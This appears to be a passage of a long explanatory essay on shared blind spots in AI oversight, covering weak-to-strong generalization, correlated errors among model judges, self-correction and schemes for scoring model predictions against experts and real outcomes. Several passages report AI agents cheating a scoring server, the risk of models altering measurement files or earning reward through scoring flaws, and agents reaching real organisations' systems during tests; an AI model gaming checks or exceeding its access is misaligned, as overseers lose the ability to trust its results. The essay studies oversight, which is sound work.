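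Their explanation is that the large model had already learned how to do these tasks from its original training text, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do. They list this as a limitation, because that text contained plenty of competent human work of the same kind. The limitation is serious for shared errors, because if the text contains no accepted correction, the model may have no better answer for the labels to bring out.

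The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which a real overseer with a blind spot doesn't have.

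Larger student models copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers. They warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are human, because the student models had no particular reason to learn how a small language model makes mistakes, whereas future models will have learned a great deal about how people make them.

### Why systematic errors are worse

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error in the labels but not the number. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When they built supervisors whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, it barely improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question and asked the student for its own. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding confidence raised it only to about 0.05, compared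 with about 0.8 on the original questions.

A student model can easily reproduce shared errors. If all the errors in a medical dataset concern ulcers, every label on ulcers may be "acid". The student then has a simple, consistent rule to learn, and more labels help no more than extra voters who have all copied one authority.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar result mathematically for simple learners whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on which kind of error is large.

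Li and Cai also examine whether a student could detect errors by comparing several supervisors. Suppose three supervisors estimate a quantity as 10, 12 and 14. Their errors are −2, 0 and 2 if the truth is 12, and −7, −5 and −3 if it is 17. The estimates are the same either way, so comparing them can't reveal an error that all three supervisors share. They also construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. Without some correct labels, any method of telling whether the supervisor helps or harms will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

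A small number of correct labels can be enough, because a larger student doesn't need more of them. But when everyone shares a blind spot, people can't supply those labels from what they already believe, so the labels have to come from a checker or from outcomes.

### Later attempts to do better

According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student generally can't recover the truth by combining its earlier data with its supervisor's labels when both are biased. A model trained on the medical writing of 1975 and then rated by doctors of that time would be in that position.

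*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the new questions differed from the earlier ones. Misleading associations can cause this, as when a supervisor has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that the student may fail to improve, even with unlimited labels, if unusual cases such as cows on sand are more or less common in the new data than in the supervisor's training data. Retraining the student on the answers it was most confident about helped considerably. That should work less well for a shared error, because a student that learned from the same literature as its supervisor may be very confident and wrong.

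The most impressive result so far comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two human researchers had spent a week adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a chat dataset. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But a method from the project produced no significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

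The agents were looking for ways to learn from a flawed supervisor, but they could submit their attempts as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Even so, some cheated, for example by telling the student to choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem. A method found using these scores could help with shared errors if it also works where no answer key exists, but the experiment can't show that it does. Anthropic warns that such agents may eventually produce an "alien science" that people find hard to verify.

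### Can other models act as independent judges?

Developers often ask a second model to judge the first, and a model from another company might seem independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

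| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

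Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two models with nothing in common would still choose the same one fairly often. The answer keys also serve as overseers, and some may contain mistakes. Two models that are both right would then appear to share an error. But neither explanation easily accounts for the differences between pairs of models on the same questions.

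Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated stronger models because it rejected correct answers on questions it had gotten wrong. Both errors occur when the overseer, here the judge, is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity in a way that takes account of how accurate the models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often, even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses

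similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also captures near misses.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation exists because better models give better answers and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on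 the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. In the more accurate groups, models from different developers made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because developers will rely most on model judges when answers become too difficult for people to check. The study covers open models from before February 2025, so the trend may have changed since developers began training models more heavily with checkers.

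Both studies use questions with known answers, so at least some of the models had access to the corrections. They show that other models are poor independent judges even then. Models would probably agree even more closely on an error with no accepted correction in any model's training text, but no benchmark can measure that.

### When a model judges itself

A model can also fail to correct a mistake for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, as if the model had written it. The 14 open models tested were of the kind that answer without long written reasoning. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial sums to mistaken steps in longer mathematics problems. Tsui calculated

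gap = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error / accuracy after the user's error)

The average gap was 64.5%. With a gap that size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error came from a user would reach it only about 28% of the time when the error was in its own answer. Tsui calls this a "blind spot", but it is quite different from a collective one, because the models evidently had the knowledge to correct the error.

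The likely cause is that the examples used to train models to follow instructions mostly show finished, correct answers. In the ordinary datasets Tsui examined, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average gap by 89.3%, and training on about 5,300 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. Models that reason at length are already trained on many such corrections, so this weakness should matter less for the leading models of 2026.

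The models had not made the inserted errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This result matters more for shared errors. Asking a model to review its work as if a stranger had written it prompts some corrections it could already make, but the models still missed most of their own mistakes, possibly because they lacked the information needed to recognize them.

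### Finding overseers who differ

One remedy is to choose judges that are less alike, but switching to another company's model helps little. In Kim's data, after adjustment for factors such as accuracy, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies on one leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the other. Models trained on different text should differ more, but neither study tested models whose training text was truly separate.

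Historical models come closest to an overseer without the blind spot. A model trained only on text from before 1900 can't have learned a mistake that people first made in 1950, so it could be a useful second opinion on whether a modern belief is as obvious as it seems. But it will have the errors of its own period, and today's historical models are too weak to judge much technical work. Models trained mainly on different languages are another possibility, although scientists around the world read many of the same papers.

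Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found some evidence that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes are less like their own. The students also learned to answer some questions that the same models got wrong when trained on correct answers instead, because the weaker supervisor had knowledge they lacked. But a judge that makes different mistakes is useful only where it is right and the others are wrong.

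People from different traditions can provide that kind of knowledge. During Boston's smallpox epidemic of 1721, the minister Cotton Mather urged doctors to try inoculation, which he had learned about from Onesimus, a West African man he had enslaved. Nearly all the town's doctors opposed it, but one, Zabdiel Boylston, inoculated more than 200 people. About 2% of them died, compared with about 14% of those who caught smallpox naturally. A panel of Boston doctors would have voted the idea down even with Onesimus as a member. It mattered that Mather listened to him and Boylston tested the idea, so a developer who averages the ratings of a diverse panel may lose most of the benefit of its diversity. Different traditions also share many errors, such as the acceptance of slavery in much of the ancient world.

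Debate is a proposal meant to give the dissenting side a better hearing. Two models argue for opposite answers, and an overseer decides who won. A debater assigned to argue that bacteria cause ulcers would have had a reason to find the 1940 paper on silver stains and use it against Palmer's study. An overseer who had never doubted Palmer could then have checked that one point. Similarly, AlphaProof had to try to disprove statements as well as prove them.

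Debate works best when the overseer can check the point that settles the argument. If the overseer has to choose the answer that sounds more plausible, they will still rely on their existing belief, and training the debaters to win will teach them to appeal to it. Someone also has to include the unpopular answer among the options. Goel and colleagues suggest studying how similarity between models affects debate, since two models with the same blind spot may both overlook the best argument.

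### Are the overseers becoming more alike?

All these remedies need people or models that think differently, and widespread use of the same few models may be making such differences rarer. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani review the evidence in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026). In one set of studies, language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity, and an author's politics, personality, gender or age became harder to predict from the writing. College admission essays written entirely by models were also very similar to one another, and asking the models to write as different people did not remove the similarity.

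Sourati and colleagues add that the opinions models give tend to reflect the views of Western, liberal, well-educated and well-off men, so the common style isn't a neutral average. People who adopt the models' phrases and arguments contribute to the feedback loop that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes.

The evidence that writing is converging is stronger than the evidence that thought is. Two people can use the same model to tidy their sentences and still disagree about substance. Sourati and colleagues argue in an opinion article that perspectives and reasoning are converging too, but a loss of variety in style doesn't establish a loss of variety in belief. The loss of variety in style does make it harder to tell whether authors worked independently, because similar wording no longer suggests that one copied another.

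The danger for oversight is more direct when the overseers use a model. If ten doctors each ask the same model for a first opinion before rating an answer, their ratings may share that model's mistakes, even if the doctors trained very differently. Asking them to record their own judgement before seeing the model's would at least preserve their initial disagreements.

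## How would one monitor a model's mistakes as it meets the world?

Recording judgements in advance also gives a simple way to monitor a model that gets to test its beliefs. Before each test, the people monitoring the model write down what it predicts and what experts predict. Afterwards, they check both predictions against the outcome.

### Keeping the record

The record has to specify exactly what measurement will settle the question. Both sides could claim success on "Do bacteria matter in ulcers?", so a better question is "Will at least half of these 50 patients still be free of ulcers a year after taking an antibiotic?" The record also needs the model's answer, the probability the model assigns to that answer, and the model's version, because developers often change their models.

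The experts should also give probabilities, without seeing the model's answer or one another's. The outcome can reveal a blind spot only if nearly all of them confidently give the same answer. If they split, the question is an open controversy. Nobody may change the record once the test has started.

The scheme sorts the mistakes into three groups. In an inherited error, the model and the consensus are wrong in the same way. In a new error, the consensus is right and the model is wrong. In a corrected error, the consensus is wrong and the model is right. An overseer who shares the blind spot can tell these groups apart only by checking the outcome.

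Part of such a record for ulcer patients in 1980 might have looked like this. The probabilities are invented, but the outcomes fit what doctors know now.

| Claim | Experts' probability | Model's probability | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An acid-reducing drug heals most ulcers within weeks | 95% | 95% | True | No error |
| A silver stain shows bacteria in most inflamed stomachs | 5% | 60% | True | Corrected |
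| An antibiotic with bismuth cures most ulcer patients | 5% | 5% | True | Inherited |
| Ulcers are just as common in people whose stomachs make no acid | 5% | 60% | False | New |

Once the model receives the result, the monitor asks the question again in a new session. If the model now answers correctly, it has corrected the inherited error. The record should keep such cases apart from those in which the model predicted the result, because learning from a result is much easier than predicting it. Still, learning from a result isn't automatic. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) cites research in which language models depart from Bayes' rule when evidence arrives piece by piece.

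The last step is to check whether the correction carries over to related beliefs, because a model can accept a new rule and still calculate with the old one, as the leading models did in Zhang's Decay World. Before the test, people list questions whose answers should change if the claim is true. If antibiotics cure ulcers, for example, a model should become less likely to recommend surgery on the vagus nerve and should give less weight to Palmer's failure to find bacteria. The list should also include questions whose answers should stay the same, in case the model starts to blame bacteria for diseases they don't cause.

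Comparing several models may help explain where an error came from, because a bias that appears in every family of models is more likely to come from human text than from one developer's methods. *AssayBench* (2026) asks models to predict the results of experiments that look for the genes behind a particular cell behaviour. GPT models named too many genes involved in cell division, and Gemini models named too many involved in an organism's development. All the models named too many genes linked to disease, probably because people write so much about them.

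### Scoring confidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give a probability of 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures calibration and knowledge together. For a single claim it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if it was false. The overall score is the average across all claims, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

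The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose that 70% of claims of some kind are true. A forecaster who says 70% for each will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who says 95% to sound decisive will average about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%.

In the invented ulcer record, the experts score 0.45 and the model scores 0.36, where lower is better. Both would have done better by assigning 50% to every claim. The model beats the experts because it was less confident on the two claims where they disagreed. Its penalty for being wrong about acid was 0.36, while the experts' penalty for being wrong about the silver stain was 0.90.

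So a model can be wrong most of the time when it departs from the consensus and still score better than the experts. If the experts give some claims a 5% chance of being true and the model gives them 60%, the model will have the better average score if more than 32.5% of those claims are true, which is halfway between the two probabilities.

A model can also be well calibrated while knowing rather little. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.061 for its human baseline on forecasting questions and 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Adjusting the model's probabilities with a standard statistical method reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.104 to 0.034, below the human gap of 0.055. But its Brier score improved only to 0.129, about twice the human score.

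Good calibration doesn't rule out a blind spot either. If a model assigns 95% probability to each of 100 accepted claims and 95 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score below 0.05. But the five false claims may all be about ulcers, and the model would then have been confidently wrong about every disputed point in that subject. A monitor therefore has to score each subject separately, and score the model's disagreements with experts separately from its other claims.

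### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a laboratory decides that a model's departures from consensus are worth testing only if more than 10% of them are right. It tests 20 departures and finds that 6 are right. If the true rate were 10%, the laboratory would expect 2, and the chance of 6 or more would be

P(6 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 20 ≈ 0.011

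where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 are right. A rate of 10% is therefore hard to believe. The best estimate is 30%, although with so few tests anything from about 12% to 54% is plausible.

A model that disputes 20 beliefs experts agree on, and is wrong about 14 of them, can still be a good guide to where to look for errors. If just 1% of the beliefs experts agree on are false, one that this model disputes is about thirty times as likely to be false as one picked at random. A supervisor who counted only the model's mistakes would miss this and might switch it off.

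The calculation assumes that the 20 departures are independent. If six of them follow from the single idea that bacteria cause ulcers, they are evidence of only one correct idea, and the figure of 0.011 no longer applies. The laboratory also has to fix the number of tests in advance instead of stopping when the results look good. If it monitors 100 models whose departures are right only 10% of the time, about one of them will pass by luck.

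Testing disagreements has a more basic limit, which is that it can never find an inherited error. When the model and the experts share a false belief, they agree, and the belief never reaches the list. Someone has to test beliefs that nobody disputes. If 1% of them are false, the chance of meeting at least one false belief in *n* random tests is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If 1% of the beliefs are false, it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Most laboratories could not afford 299 experiments on things everyone already believes, so the choice of tests matters. If people can pick out a group in which 5% of the beliefs are false, they need only 59 tests for the same chance. Beliefs that rest on a single method, such as one stain, would be a reasonable place to start.

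There is also no complete list of agreed beliefs to sample at random, because people seldom write down the most obvious ones, such as the belief that the stomach was sterile. A model could help by reading methods sections and listing the assumptions behind each procedure, but it may miss those that never appear in its training text.

### Models, experts and real outcomes

Researchers have already carried out parts of this scheme. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an influential early example built from recent papers. Each of its 200 main questions shows two versions of a paper's summary, one with the real result and one altered to report a different but plausible result. A language model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better. The models averaged 81.4% correct, compared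 with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Both groups were more accurate when they were more confident.

Experts and models mostly struggled with different questions. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, but 0.75 between models. The models were therefore probably right on many questions that most of the experts got wrong. That is encouraging, but choosing the wrong summary of an unfamiliar study is not the same as sharing a false belief with the rest of one's field. The models may also have relied on patterns in how scientists write. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench.

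Later tests have been harder for models. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025. The models had no web access, and many questions required a number or an explanation rather than a multiple-choice answer. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated as impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The most useful questions for finding blind spots would be the fifth of "predictable" ones that experts still got wrong, though colleagues may not share one expert's confident mistake.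 The best models in this study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had several successors.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had up to eight hours, a computer and web access to rank a set of experiments by their measured results, such as how much of a chemical each reaction produced. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. On 100 tasks from published papers, Opus 5.5 had the best score, 0.478. It refused 56 of the tasks because a safety filter flagged them as biologically risky, which left no predictions to monitor on those tasks.

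Tu and colleagues compared the models with measurements and with one another, but not with experts. The models' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), partly because the models relied too much on simple trends. When the experiments in a group differed in a quantity such as temperature, the models ranked them in almost perfect order of that quantity in a quarter of groups, but the real results followed such an order in only 11%. When models predicted their own scores, they overestimated them by 0.20 on average.

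The study also included 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have read. In one, all the models ranked battery liquids almost perfectly by how well they conduct electricity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. In another, they ranked liquids from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand, and no model scored above 0.07. The second task had only eight liquids, so chance played a part. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that a model that is right about one property will be right about another.

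Many economists publish a plan before they run a study. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models these plans and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. To put different outcomes on one scale, she measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally vary. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 of the reported effect, while always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082. The models' ranges for each effect also contained the result about as often as they should have.

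Many of the effects were close to zero, so small average errors are less impressive than they seem. Vivalt compares the forecasts with simple rules, not with economists' predictions, and asks what research adds if its results are so easy to predict. An earlier study, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. The models' training data may have included accounts of some of those experiments, and the models were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

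Experts still have the advantage on some practical questions. *Edustories* (2026) asked teaching experts and models to predict how real classroom cases turned out. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and the models 46% to 58%. In most of the experts' mistakes, they predicted that the teacher's approach would succeed in the short term, but it failed. This pattern looks like shared optimism, although no one tested for that belief directly.

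### When experts agree and are wrong

None of these studies was designed to measure how often a model is right when experts agree on a wrong answer. A model could score higher than experts on average by doing well on questions they disagree about, while repeating every mistake they all make.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, comes closest to isolating shared expert error. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many buy something. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of such tests, looked at 50 pairs of pages and predicted which version had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, which is about chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.53). Dooskin estimates that their combined answers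 were equivalent to fewer than two independent opinions.

AI judges had the same problem. Two of Google's models agreed with each other (kappa of 0.74) far more than with the real outcomes (about 0.2). Practitioners and models both seem to have learned a theory of good web design that does little to predict what customers do. The evidence is limited because the test had only 50 pairs and the research comes from a company that sells this kind of product. Dooskin also scores the experts and the models separately, whereas the most useful figure for a monitor would be the models' accuracy on the 26 tests that the expert majority got wrong.

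*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) classifies 40 cases by whether the result would surprise an informed layperson. In one, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Four models got this case right only 39% of the time, although the study is so famous that they had probably read about it. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer barely helped on surprising cases, so the mistakes were stable. GPT-5.2, however, was right on about 94% of the harder surprising questions. Because economists already know these results, the cases test whether a model repeats a popular error, not whether it can correct an error that experts make.

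A study could fill this gap with existing technology. It would collect experts' probabilities for the outcomes of unpublished experiments, select the questions on which nearly all the experts were confident, and wait for the results. But if experts are wrong on only a few per cent of such questions, the study would need hundreds of experiments to find enough errors to score.

### Ruling out a false discovery

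When a reported result contradicts the experts and supports the model, the result may be wrong. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. A monitor who had credited a model with predicting this result would have had to withdraw the credit a few months later, so any apparent correction of the experts should be treated as provisional at first.

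Testing an instrument on a sample whose correct result is already known can expose a fault. If the laboratory in Perth had put a known slow-growing microbe through its two-day routine, the empty plate would have shown that two days was too short. Repeating a measurement with a method that has different weaknesses can also expose errors. A stain can produce misleading shapes and a culture can pick up contamination, but the two are unlikely to point to the same organism in the same patients by accident.

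Chance is a bigger problem when there are many tests. Suppose we test 299 randomly chosen agreed beliefs, three of which are false, and each test has an 80% chance of exposing a false belief and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a true one. The tests will produce about 15 false alarms and two or three real discoveries. Repeating the 17 or so tests that flagged a belief, using new samples, would leave about one false alarm and two real discoveries. A second repeat would remove nearly all remaining false alarms.

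Recorded answers can also be wrong. Dooskin found that 148 of 336 recorded winners came from tests that found no statistically significant difference between the pages. The AI judge agreed more with the full list of winners than with the reliable ones alone. Whoever recorded the doubtful winners probably relied on the same ideas about web design that the model had learned, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the model can predict what customers will do.

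A model may also get a good score while predicting no better than a simple rule. In collections of past A/B tests, the new version of the page usually wins, so always choosing it gives an accuracy of 75% to 85%. On one set of Dooskin's tests, the judge was right on 75.8% of its most confident calls, but always choosing the new version would have been right on 93.9%. Monitors should therefore compare every model with simple rules like this one.

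Models that can act have more ways to exploit the scoring. They might find the answer online, choose only easy cases, or change the file that holds the measurements. Tu and colleagues kept the results and the scoring program in a separate system that the models could not reach. They also searched the records for signs that a model had come across the original paper and found them in 110 of 1,300 runs, but those runs did not score reliably higher.

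When a model helps to produce the outcome it is scored on, it is useful to check a second measurement that doesn't affect its reward. If a hospital rewards a model when patients report no stomach pain, the model could succeed by recommending painkillers, some of which cause ulcers. The hospital should therefore also examine a random sample of patients by endoscopy. If reported pain falls but the number of ulcers does not, the model is earning rewards through a flaw in the scoring.

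### Starting where mistakes are cheap

A model whose departures from consensus are right 30% of the time will be wrong in about 14 of every 20 tests it proposes. Little is lost if each test means leaving culture plates in the incubator for three more days, but the failures could do serious harm if each test changes the treatment of a group of patients. When tests take few resources, researchers can also repeat them to distinguish a discovery from an accident.

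At the least demanding stage, the model takes no action and only predicts the results of studies that other people are already running. Published study plans provide a steady supply of these. At the next stage, the model runs programs or works in a simulator like the ones ARIA built. Research on AI itself suits this stage well, because people can often compare two methods by running both. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) assembled 1,585 test questions about such comparisons, and groups of five experts also made predictions for 45 difficult ones.

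Laboratory work comes after that, starting with disposable materials and procedures that people can stop. Tests on patients come last, under the same rules as any other medical trial. Before allowing each new stage, people should check how often the model's departures have turned out to be right. They should also start a new record for each stage, since the battery liquids example suggests that success on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

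A test is reversible only if its effects stay where people can undo them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested reached the systems of real organisations, so people running even a small test should check what the model can affect.

Starting with quick tests can leave errors undetected, because the quickest results are not always the ones that matter. Testing a model only on whether ulcers heal within six weeks could fail to correct its mistaken claim that acid is their main cause.
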